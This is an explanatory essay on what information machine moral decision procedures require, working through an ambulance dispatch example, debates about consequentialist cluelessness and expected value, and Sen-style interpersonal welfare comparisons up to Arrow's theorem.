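# What ethical machines need to know: the information requirements of moral decision procedures, and their use in transport and healthcare

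## What does it mean for a moral decision procedure to need information?

A moral decision procedure is a series of steps that an agent, human or machine, follows to make a choice that matters morally. Its information requirement is the set of facts, probabilities and values the agent must have before the procedure can produce an answer. For example, an ambulance dispatcher who gives priority to the patient who stands to gain most needs an estimate of each patient's prospects, while one who serves calls in order needs only a record of when each call arrived.

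These requirements matter in practice for machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave toward people in morally acceptable ways. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) argues that machines should represent ethical principles explicitly, and describes a program that drew a principle from examples of correct ethical judgements and then acted on it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) explains that the related field of value alignment usually shapes a machine's behaviour through human feedback instead of giving it explicit moral reasoning. Language models can also act as advisers that help people think through moral questions, and *Beyond Ethical Alignment*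 (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how well they do this.

An agent can make a moral choice in several ways. A consequentialist procedure ranks the options by the value of their expected outcomes and selects the best. It therefore needs an estimate of each option's outcomes and a measure of how good or bad they would be.

A deontological procedure tests options against duties, rights or prohibitions, such as a duty to keep promises or a ban on lying, and discards those that fail. When two duties conflict, the agent also needs a way to rank or weight them.

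A satisficing procedure examines options in turn and takes the first that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing". For example, someone who needs a hospital bed for a patient within half an hour might ring hospitals until one can provide a bed in time, without learning whether the next hospital on the list had one sooner.

A heuristic is a simple rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. One type, the fast-and-frugal tree, consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the agent can decide after each answer without going on to the remaining questions.

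Designers can also combine procedures. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe hybrid machines that apply rules first and maximise utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, only when the rules conflict.

### Decision procedures and criteria of rightness

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, a criterion that is far from a workable procedure. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) sets out what an exact calculation would require. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven quantities: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, "fecundity" (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), "purity" (the chance that the opposite kind will not follow) and extent (the number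 of people it reaches). The decision-maker starts with one person and weighs every distinguishable pleasure against every distinguishable pain that the act seems likely to cause that person, both at first and later on. The decision-maker then does the same for everyone else whose interests are at stake and adds up the results.

Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the full calculation every time. He wrote that the process need not be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", although one may always keep it in view. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, quotes this remark in reply to the objection that utilitarianism demands the impossible because nobody can work out all the consequences of each act for every person. On his reading, people who raise this objection mistake a criterion for a decision procedure. This reply defends the criterion,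 but the person deciding still needs information. Bentham added that an actual deliberation becomes more exact the nearer it comes to the full calculation, so greater accuracy requires more facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* credits the philosopher R. Eugene Bales with drawing the modern distinction, in 1971, between what makes an act right and how to decide what to do. Given this distinction, the information a machine needs depends less on the moral theory behind it. A utilitarian designer may conclude that a machine does most good by following fixed rules, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that these could be the same rules a follower of Kant would choose. The two designers' machines would then need the same information, even though the designers disagree about what makes an act right.

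Bales also noticed that in one sense every principle is usable, however little the agent knows. A person with no idea what her acts will lead to can still derive an instruction from utilitarianism: perform the act that would maximise utility. But she lacks that instruction under what Bales called "an immediately helpful description", one that picks out something she can go and do. Holly Smith's *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* (2012) turned this into a definition. Suppose a principle prescribes acts because they have some feature F, such as maximising utility or keeping a promise. An agent can use the principle only if she believes of some particular act that she can perform it and that it has F. These beliefs must also be ones that would lead her to the prescription if she wanted guidance from the principle. A consequentialist or deontological procedure therefore requires whatever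 information the agent needs to connect F with an act she can perform.

Smith separates a narrow ability to use a principle from a broad one. For example, John follows the rule of giving his wife a card on their wedding anniversary and on no other day. He gives her a card today because he believes it is their anniversary, but the anniversary is next week. John can use his rule in the narrow sense, because he derives an instruction from it, but not in the broad sense, because the instruction does not fit the rule. Machines fail in both senses. If a fact is missing, a procedure may return nothing. If a false record takes its place, the procedure returns a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

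For agents who lack facts, Smith proposes a ranked list of decision guides, from which the agent uses the highest one her knowledge allows. In a later article, Smith's examples of possible guides are doing what is most likely to be objectively right, doing what will maximise expected value, and doing what one's predecessor in office did in similar circumstances. The last requires knowledge of past practice but no forecast. Peter Graham (2019), reviewing Smith's book *Making Morality Work*, objects that an agent may be unsure how to rank the guides themselves. Smith answers with further principles for ranking the guides, and others for ranking those principles, but Graham doubts that people become more certain as the questions become more abstract. He also thinks her definition is too strict, because it demands full belief. In his example, a utilitarian knows enough to press a button that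 has a 50% chance of raising total utility and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Information requirements therefore depend on the choice at hand as well as on the procedure, since an agent who knows that one option can only match or beat the other doesn't need to know which will happen.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that the main challenge for machines is developing adequate decision procedures rather than finding criteria of rightness. A designer who has settled on a criterion still has to get the machine to gather the morally relevant facts, use them to compare the options, identify which options are permissible, and carry one out.

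### Kinds of information

A case from Baum and Slavkovik shows how varied those facts are. A content moderation system has to decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child during the Vietnam War. The system needs information about the present situation, including what the picture shows, its status as a historical document and who is likely to see it. It needs a list of its options, which are to censor the post or leave it up, and the likely effects of each with their probabilities, such as distress to young users or the loss of a record of war. It also needs the values at stake, meaning how much protection from distress counts against historical memory, and the rules that apply, including any ban on material resembling child pornography. It may also need information about people's intentions, their consent and the promises made to them. The person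 who posted the picture meant to inform the public, and the woman in it, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is alive and may have views on its use.

Moral decision procedures use this information differently, but they all need it. Smith points out that even rules that sound undemanding depend on facts. A judge who must not convict the innocent has to find out whether the defendant is guilty, and a speaker who must not lie needs to know whether a statement is true.

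An early survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues sets out these differences in a table. It compares four types of ethical theory by the input a machine would work on, the criterion for its decision and the mechanism that connects them. The four include virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses, and particularism, which holds that no general principle fits all cases, so each needs its own assessment.

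| Type of theory | Input | Decision criterion | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological ethics | The action (mental states and consequences) | Rules and duties | Fit with a rule |
| Consequentialism | The action (consequences) | Comparative well-being | Maximising utility |
| Virtue ethics | Properties of the agent | Virtues | Displaying a virtue |
| Particularism | The situation (context, features, intentions, consequences) | Rules of thumb and precedent; every situation is unique | Fit with rules or precedent |

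The deontological row includes mental states because a moral verdict can depend on them. If John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth by mistake, a Kantian will call his act wrong despite its good result, and only someone who knows his intention can reach that verdict. Bench-Capon drops this requirement for the machine's own motives, since he asks only that a machine behave as an ethical person would, but the intentions of the people it deals with can still matter.

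The table is an incomplete guide to information requirements. It names kinds of input but not how much is needed, where it comes from or how reliable it must be, and the single entry "consequences" covers both a count of survivors and a forecast over decades. It also has no row for satisficing or heuristics, because it sorts theories of what is right, and an agent can settle for a good-enough option or use a simple rule under more than one such theory. Elsewhere, the survey describes heuristics as shortcuts for a machine that cannot compute utilities in time, and warns that somebody must then verify whether the shortcut still gives correct results.

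### Where the information comes from

A machine can get information on the spot from sensors, records or the people in front of it, but much of its knowledge is built in before any particular case arises. In Bench-Capon's account, the designer chooses a utility function or a set of rules, and the machine only maximises the function or obeys the rules. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers have built in so far, including general principles such as Kant's categorical imperative, the rules of particular domains such as traffic law and the rules of the air, and ways of weighing benefits against costs.

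Built-in knowledge makes a procedure seem to need less information than it does. A rule that a machine can apply after checking a single fact may rest on years of study by the people who wrote it. Built-in knowledge also can't cover every case. Bench-Capon thinks foreseeing every exception to a rule is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence of an act, which is why laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave courts to apply them to the facts of each case. A machine with a vague rule also needs those facts and some way to interpret them.

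A designer can also give the machine training data, examples from which it learns a pattern. The examples may come from experts or, as Zhong and colleagues record, from surveys of the general public. The designer does not have to write the rules down, but needs many cases with consistent labels. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the machine may learn the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike those in its data.

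Computation is a separate requirement, because an agent can hold every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what follows from them. *Resource Bounded Agents*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak in which fully checking just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency involves about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations and would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. A fair comparison between procedures has to count all of these requirements, since a designer can often reduce one by increasing another, for instance by analysing thousands of past cases to find the three questions that a machine will later ask.

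### Factual and moral uncertainty

Even a well-informed agent will be unsure of some things. Björn Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, distinguishes factual uncertainty, which is not knowing how things are or what an action will cause, from moral uncertainty, which is not knowing which moral principles are correct.

Factual uncertainty can change what an agent ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows this. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. The first will very likely bring relief but not a complete cure. One of the other two will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. With full information, she ought to prescribe the complete cure, but given what she knows, she ought to prescribe the first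 drug, even though she can be certain that it is not the best of the three. So a sensible procedure takes account of how bad the errors would be, not just which act is most likely to be objectively right. To follow it, Jill needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

Lundgren adds that good reasoning cannot make up for a missing input. A machine that applies the correct moral theory without error, but has no access to one relevant factor, cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in that factor. If the situations require different acts, it will get one of them wrong. He concludes that ethicists must also examine which inputs a machine needs and which are acceptable for it to use, a question he calls the input-selection problem.

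Lundgren argues against the common method of working out what is right in idealised cases, where all the facts are known, and leaving uncertainty to the theory of rational choice. He objects that how much uncertainty one may accept is itself a moral question. How fast an autonomous vehicle ought to drive depends on how reliably it can recognise a pedestrian, and somebody has to decide what risk of failure is tolerable. A defender of the idealising method can reply that expected utility already covers this, because it assigns a probability and a negative value to failing to recognise a pedestrian. This reply works where the probabilities are known, but it is weaker where the machine has false information or nobody has thought of the relevant possibility.

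Better measurement cannot resolve moral uncertainty. Perfect survival statistics would not establish how much a promise should weigh against a chance of saving a life. But moral uncertainty affects how much a machine has to find out, because the correct principle determines which facts matter. A machine that weighs both promises and outcomes needs the call log and the medical forecast, while a machine with a single principle might need only one of them. Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining many people's moral views, which some designers hope will avoid the problem, only moves the moral choices elsewhere, since someone must still decide whose views count, how to elicit them and how to combine them. This approach also increases the information required, because people's opinions must be collected too.

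### Two callers and one ambulance

An invented case lets us compare the procedures on the same data. Two callers are waiting for an ambulance. The emergency service has one free, and a second will come later. The dispatch system has to choose which caller gets the free ambulance and which waits for the second.

Caller A rings first, and the service promises A an ambulance. A survives with probability 0.90 if served first and 0.80 if served second. Caller B then rings to report an unresponsive person. With probability 0.4 this person is in cardiac arrest, in which case he or she survives with probability 0.50 if served first and dies if served second. With probability 0.6 the person has only fainted and will survive either way.

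| Patient | Chance of survival if served first | Chance of survival if served second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B, if in cardiac arrest (probability 0.4) | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, if in a faint (probability 0.6) | 1 | 1 |

Here B is the unresponsive person, not the person on the telephone. The factual uncertainty is about B's condition and, within each row of the table, who will survive. The moral uncertainty is about the promise to A and whether calling first gives a person any claim. In a real service, the designer could build in the survival figures from records of earlier emergencies, and the promise would be in the log of A's call. But the system can learn about B's condition only from the person now on the line.

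## What must a machine know to choose by consequences?

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) listed four things that would let a robot follow a consequentialist procedure: a way to describe the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the situation each action would lead to, and a way to evaluate how good that situation would be.

The dispatch system in the ambulance case has all four in a simple form. It has information about who is waiting, can take only two actions, predicts their results from the table of survival chances, and can evaluate those results by counting survivors.

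Gips thought it extremely difficult to write a program that predicts the effects of actions, but he saw the ethical question as how to evaluate those effects. Most consequentialist evaluations, he wrote, are weighted sums, which multiply a measure of how well each person fares by the weight given to that person and add up the results. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A designer worried about justice might give more weight to people who are badly off. The designer must also decide whom to include in the sum, and Gips asked about fetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots.

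He concluded that consequentialism looks like the most scientific basis for a robot's ethics but has "a tremendous problem of measurement", because it requires predictions of people's well-being that can be added together or at least compared. Some robot builders have been more optimistic. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of its actions, and argues that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duties or virtues. But the simulation only predicts results, so somebody still has to supply the values for judging them.

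### Counting the numbers

An action usually has several possible results, so the machine needs probabilities as well as values. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the standard definition. If action *a* could lead to outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on up to Oₙ, its expected value is

EV(*a*) = Pr(O₁ | *a*) × V(O₁) + Pr(O₂ | *a*) × V(O₂) + … + Pr(Oₙ | *a*) × V(Oₙ)

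Here Pr(O₁ | *a*) is the probability of the first outcome if the agent performs *a*, and V(O₁) is that outcome's value. The result is an average weighted by probability, so it may not equal the value of any single outcome.

Suppose each V is a weighted sum of the kind Gips described. With *m* options, *n* possible outcomes for each option and *k* people affected, the machine needs *m* × *n* probabilities, *m* × *n* × *k* measures of well-being and *k* weights. For example, five options with 20 outcomes each and 100 people affected require 100 probabilities, 10,000 measures of well-being and 100 weights.

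The number of options and outcomes also grows quickly. If the result depends on ten separate yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. A dispatcher with ten ambulances and ten callers can pair them in 3,628,800 ways, so even a machine with all the data may lack the time to compare every option.

Simplifying assumptions can cut these totals. In the ambulance case, each option has four possible outcomes: both patients live, only A lives, only B lives, or neither does. The full calculation needs 8 probabilities, 16 measures of well-being and 2 weights. The system in the example needs only the six survival chances in the table and the probability that B is in cardiac arrest. These are enough because the example counts every survivor as 1 and every death as 0, and the expected number of survivors is the sum of the two patients' chances. This simplification depends on a moral assumption,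 since counting survivors ignores how long each patient will live and in what health.

### Solving the ambulance case

The expected number of survivors for each option is:

- Send the ambulance to A: 0.90 + (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 1) = 1.50
- Send the ambulance to B: 0.80 + (0.4 × 0.50) + (0.6 × 1) = 1.60

The system sends the ambulance to B. Its calculation does not include the promise to A. That promise would matter to a consequentialist only through its effects, for instance if breaking it made people stop trusting the service, and the designer would have to add those effects to the table.

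The system could have reached the same decision with less precise information. Sending the ambulance to B instead of A lowers A's chance of survival by 0.10. It raises B's chance by 0.50 if B is in cardiac arrest and makes no difference if B has fainted. So B should get the ambulance whenever the probability of cardiac arrest is above 0.2, and estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. The weights don't have to be exact either. At the original probability of 0.4, B's expected gain is 0.20, so A's survival would have to count more than twice as much as B's to reverse the decision.

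### When a further question is worth asking

The person on the line may be able to tell the system more about B. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the system learns a fact before deciding. Suppose first that one question would reveal B's condition for certain and take no time. The expected numbers of survivors would then be:

| B's condition | Send to A | Send to B | Better choice |
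|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest (probability 0.4) | 0.90 | 1.30 | B |
| Faint (probability 0.6) | 1.90 | 1.80 | A |

Before asking, the system doesn't know which answer it will get, but it will make the better choice in either case. Its expected result is (0.4 × 1.30) + (0.6 × 1.90) = 1.66. Without asking, its best expected result is 1.60, so the information is worth 0.06 expected lives.

All of that gain comes from the case in which B has fainted, which has probability 0.6. The system then redirects the ambulance to A, whose chance of survival rises by 0.10. If B is in cardiac arrest, the answer does not change where the ambulance goes. A fact that could not change the decision would have no value here.

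In reality the question takes time, and it is worth asking only if the delay loses fewer than 0.06 expected lives. Suppose the delay harms only B, and only if B is in cardiac arrest. If it reduces B's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest from 0.50 to 0.35, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 lives, which equals the benefit of asking. To decide whether to ask, the system therefore needs to know how quickly a patient's chance of survival falls during a cardiac arrest.

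The system also needs to know how reliable the answer is. If callers correctly identify each condition 90% of the time, the question is worth about 0.038 expected lives instead of 0.06, because the system will sometimes send the ambulance to A while B is in cardiac arrest. If callers are right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the probability of cardiac arrest is still about 0.22 after a caller reports a faint. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the system would send the ambulance to B whatever the caller said.

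### Predicting what others will do

In the ambulance case, the result doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Bench-Capon adapts the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to show what changes when it does. In summer, two agents each choose to work or play. An agent that works has more than enough food for the winter, while one that plays enjoys the summer but must later ask a worker for food. The worker can give away its surplus and still survive, or refuse and feast on it while the other agent dies.

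An agent that looks only at its own options can see that playing leads to either food or death, but not which. If both agents play, both die, because neither has any food to give. An agent that plays survives only if the other works and agrees to share. If it thinks the other is 80% likely to work, and a worker is 50% likely to share, its estimated chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Bench-Capon concludes that a prudent agent will work unless it has reason to expect the other's help, or prefers pleasure to life strongly enough to take the risk.

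The worker's choice in winter requires different information. Sharing has the better immediate result, since it saves a life and the worker only gives up a feast, but the worker also has to consider how its decision will affect later years. Bench-Capon cites simulations in which social norms collapsed when nobody punished those who broke them, and others in which some tolerance helped to establish lasting cooperation. The worker therefore needs to know whether the other agent has no food because it was idle, or because it took an agreed year off and will work next summer.

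Bench-Capon thinks a machine could handle such problems with the two components of a chess program, a function that evaluates positions and a search through possible moves, and that it might predict consequences better than a person would. However, a chess program can list every legal move, but the ant's designer may not foresee everything the grasshopper could do. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun and the designer never considered this. The ant refuses to share, following its model, and the grasshopper shoots it. A person who saw the gun would change plans, but building this adaptability into a machine is much harder.

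A machine can rely less on predictions if it compares options without using probabilities. Bench-Capon discusses the philosopher John Horty's proposal that an action is right unless some alternative is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. This requires no estimate of how likely the other agent is to work, but it often fails to single out one action. In the ambulance case, sending the ambulance to B is better if B is in cardiac arrest and sending it to A is better if B has fainted, so both actions count as right. The rule also needs a complete list of the possible outcomes, so using it would not have saved the ant.

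### Consequences nobody can foresee

The dispatch system's table ends with the survival of the two patients, but the consequences of its choice continue. A survivor may have children and grandchildren, and consequentialism in its classic form counts everything that follows from an act. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this makes the theory unworkable, because we have almost no idea what the total consequences of our acts will be.

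Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's main example, in which a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman named Angie. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Richard's mercy led to the deaths of the millions of people Hitler killed. Richard could not have known this, and no one who saves a life today can know what that person's descendants will do.

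MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the rest of the argument. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and most of an act's consequences are hidden from us, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. This applies even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, because it changed who was born in every later generation. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so on this argument consequentialism must be false.

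In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves rejects an old reply that the effects of an act fade with time, like ripples on a pond. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she slightly delays other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does is a consequence of her help. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

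Shiller defends a version of the old reply that relies on chance. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffle well, its starting position makes no difference to which card you draw. Similarly, if history contains enough truly random events, two different acts may leave much the same probabilities of war or democracy a few centuries later, even though different people would be alive. This would greatly reduce the problem, but it depends on the laws of nature being indeterministic. It also assumes that the possible futures an act leaves open are morally and politically similar to a random sample of all the futures that were possible before it.

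Greaves shows that the actual good and bad effects we can't foresee will not cancel out, contrary to another reply. If an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. The total is on average about 8 units from zero after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady will therefore almost certainly outweigh the benefit to her, for better or worse.

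The expected value of those effects is a different matter. Suppose one of two acts will lead to remote outcome E₁ and the other to E₂, and we have no more reason to connect E₁ with the first act than with the second. Each arrangement then has probability ½, and the contribution to the difference between the two acts' expected values is

½ × [V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + ½ × [V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0

The dispatch system can therefore ignore the possibility that B's great-grandchild will be a tyrant, because it has no evidence that this is more likely for B's great-grandchild than for A's. A machine that uses expected consequences needs to forecast only the effects that its choice makes more or less likely in a way it can identify.

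Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a separate reason to doubt that actual consequences could guide a choice. To compare an act with its alternatives, we need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose you help an old lady instead of going to the pub. Hájek thinks there is no true answer to whether the next coin somebody tossed would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, or to which children people would have conceived. If he is right, we could not know the actual consequences of the option not taken even with unlimited information. Probabilities are one way around the problem, since it can still be true that the coin would have had an even chance of landing heads.

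### How safe is the assumption that unknown effects cancel?

The argument for ignoring unforeseen effects relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Lenman rejects this principle, and there is a serious argument against it, which is that the probabilities depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book's cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red has a probability of ½, but if you list ten colours separately, including red, its probability is 1/10.

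Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Statisticians who interpret medical trials often start from a similar assumption, and a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up all practical rationality, not just consequentialism. The assumption seems reasonable for remote effects like the tyrannical great-grandchild, where every story about one option has an equally plausible counterpart about the other.

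Assuming that effects cancel out is much less reasonable when there is evidence on both sides. Greaves calls this "complex cluelessness" and illustrates it with charities that distribute bed nets to prevent malaria. Their evaluators count the children saved, but saving children also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be harmful and others that it would be beneficial, and nobody knows how to weigh them. We can't assume that these effects cancel, because the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the simple cases a problem again.

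The dispatch system faces some complex cluelessness, since sending the ambulance to B raises the expected number of survivors and so very slightly raises the expected population. Greaves points out that ordinary choices, such as which job to accept, have the same structure, and that most people make them without feeling paralysed. According to the handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the possibility of reasons we don't know about doesn't weaken the reasons we do know about. For example, a human life doesn't lose value because other lives may also be at stake.

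A machine could record this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Greaves considers one rule under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment the agent takes seriously. If the dispatch system puts the probability of cardiac arrest between 0.3 and 0.5, B has the higher expected value throughout the range, so only B is permissible. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, both options are permissible, and the designer needs another rule to choose between them.

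Consequentialists can also reply that their theory is only a criterion of rightness. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what fundamentally matters is a prior question to whether we can reliably track it. Like Bench-Capon's defence of Bentham, this reply leaves a machine without a decision procedure. According to the handout, Lenman argues that a consequentialist could justify a procedure only by showing that it produces the best results, and that we are as clueless about the results of procedures as about those of acts. The handout suggests that there may be independent grounds for judging acts by their expected consequences, in which case the procedure would not need to be justified by its results.

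### Is expected value any easier to find?

Feldman argues that using expected value makes the information problem worse. To find the option with the best actual outcome, an agent has to know what each option would lead to and how good that would be, a task he calls "daunting". To find the option with the best expected outcome, the agent has to know every result that each option might lead to, how good each result would be and how probable it is, which he calls "double-daunting".

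Feldman makes the point with a version of the case of Jill, the doctor with three drugs. Suppose a complete cure is worth +100 and death −100, and each of the two risky drugs has an even chance of curing or killing the patient. Each then has an expected value of 0. The safe drug is worth +75 and no treatment −50, so Jill should prescribe the safe drug. The choice is easy only because the example gives her four options and all the figures. He found that doctors in the United States could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which makes about 288 million possible pairs, even ignoring doses. For each option, Jill would have to list thousands of possible outcomes, because he takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might turn out. She doesn't have even a personal estimate of the value or probability of most of them. Her patient would also die before she finished the arithmetic.

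The philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that rough estimates are good enough, and that when even these fail we may have to toss a coin. Feldman answers that this removes the supposed advantage of expected value, because if guesses are acceptable, an agent could just as well guess which act will have the best actual consequences. But Jill's case counts against this. Guessing at the best actual result would lead her to choose one of the two risky drugs, while even a rough estimate of expected value would lead her to avoid both.

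Greaves also objects that an agent can tell which of two acts has the higher expected value from the difference between them, without working out the expected value of each. The dispatch system, for example, can ignore everything that will be the same whichever patient it serves first, including B's survival after a faint. It needs only A's gain of 0.10, B's gain of 0.50 if B is in cardiac arrest, and the 0.4 probability that B is. This answers much of Feldman's argument about outcomes, but it helps less with the problem of listing the options, since the best drug may be one that Jill never thought to compare.

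A computer also removes one of Feldman's obstacles, because it can multiply and add thousands of figures almost instantly, but it still needs the figures. Feldman accepts that calculating expected value makes sense in some unusual cases, where the agent has few options, can look up success rates and side effects, and has plenty of time, and where no other factor is morally very important. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls closed problems of this kind "small worlds". The dispatch system has two options and survival figures from earlier emergencies, and it can do the sum without a noticeable delay. It may not meet Feldman's last condition, however, because the service has already promised the ambulance to A.

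## What must a machine know to compare one person's gain with another's loss?

When the dispatch system counted each survivor as 1, it treated A's survival and B's as equally valuable. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how one person's gain compares in size with another's. Lives are easy to count, but many choices involve different kinds of gain, such as relief from pain for one person and the ability to walk for another. To weigh these, a machine needs a score for how well each person fares under each option, and it needs to know which comparisons between different people's scores make sense.

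Which comparisons a machine must make depends on the moral principle it follows. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen proposed classifying principles by the information they use and the information they exclude. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) calls information "inadmissible" under a principle if changing that information alone cannot change the verdict. Majority voting, for example, uses people's votes but takes no direct account of how rich or poor the voters are or how strongly they feel, as Sen notes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*.

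Utilitarianism also excludes a good deal of information. An encyclopedia entry, *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)*, explains that Sen divided the theory into three parts. Consequentialism judges an act only by its results. Welfarism judges a state of affairs only by people's welfare, ignoring their rights and what they have earned. Sum-ranking adds up welfare without regard to its distribution, so scores of 10 and 2 are exactly as good as 6 and 6. *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen, 1979) criticises the theory without disputing consequentialism.

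### Two options and three rules

Suppose option X gives one person a score of 10 and another a score of 2, while option Y gives them 6 and 5. A machine could add the scores and choose the higher total. It could choose the option whose worst-off person has the higher score, a rule that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Or it could measure each person's gain from a baseline, such as their present situation, and multiply the gains, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. If both baselines are 0, adding selects X, while the other two rules select Y.

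Welfare scores, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, can be expressed on scales with different units and zero points. If a change of scale leaves the facts the same, it should not change a moral verdict. To test for this, Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, specify which changes preserve the information in the scores and require the ranking of options to stay the same under all of them.

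Write *uᵢ* for person *i*'s score. Each rule gives the same verdict under the following changes:

- **Adding:** replace *uᵢ* with *aᵢ* + *b* × *uᵢ*, where *b* is positive and the same for everyone, but *aᵢ* can differ from person to person.
- **Favouring the worst-off:** replace *uᵢ* with *f*(*uᵢ*), where *f* is any function that gives higher results for higher scores, and is the same for everyone.
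- **Multiplying gains:** replace *uᵢ* with *bᵢ* × *uᵢ*, where *bᵢ* is positive and can differ from person to person, and *uᵢ* is the gain from that person's baseline.

The table applies three changes to the example.

| Change | Scores under X | Scores under Y | Adding | Worst-off | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 2 | 6 and 5 | X (12 to 11) | Y (5 to 2) | Y (30 to 20) |
| Triple the second person's scores | 10 and 6 | 6 and 15 | Y (21 to 16) | Tie (6 to 6) | Y (90 to 60) |
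| Add 5 to the second person's scores | 10 and 7 | 6 and 10 | X (17 to 16) | X (7 to 6) | X (70 to 60) |
| Take the square root of every score | 3.16 and 1.41 | 2.45 and 2.24 | Y (4.69 to 4.58) | Y (2.24 to 1.41) | Y (5.48 to 4.47) |

To add two people's scores, the machine must know that their units are comparable, so that a one-point gain means as much for the second person as for the first. Tripling the second person's units reverses the result. The machine doesn't need to know who is better off, because adding 5 to the second person's scores raises both totals by 5 and X still leads by one point.

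The worst-off rule needs levels that can be compared between people. Finding the worst-off person requires knowing whether one person's 6 is really below another's 7, so adding 5 to one person's scores can reverse the rule's choice. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Taking the square root of every score shrinks large scores more than small ones, which reverses the result of adding up the scores, but it leaves everyone in the same order, so the worst-off rule still selects Y.

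Multiplying gains requires no comparison between people. If we multiply the first person's gains by *b₁* and the second's by *b₂*, the product for X becomes 20 × *b₁* × *b₂* and the product for Y becomes 30 × *b₁* × *b₂*, so Y's product is always larger. But the machine needs the right baseline for each person, and adding 5 to the second person's scores amounts to moving that person's baseline. Choosing the baseline is also a moral question, since measuring from people's present situations takes existing inequalities for granted. The rule fails when people lose, because the product of two losses is positive.

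### What if the machine has only rankings?

People can often say which option they prefer but not by how much. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed how little a machine could do with such rankings. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his Nobel lecture, lists four conditions that Arrow placed on a rule for combining them:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
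- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions if there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people.

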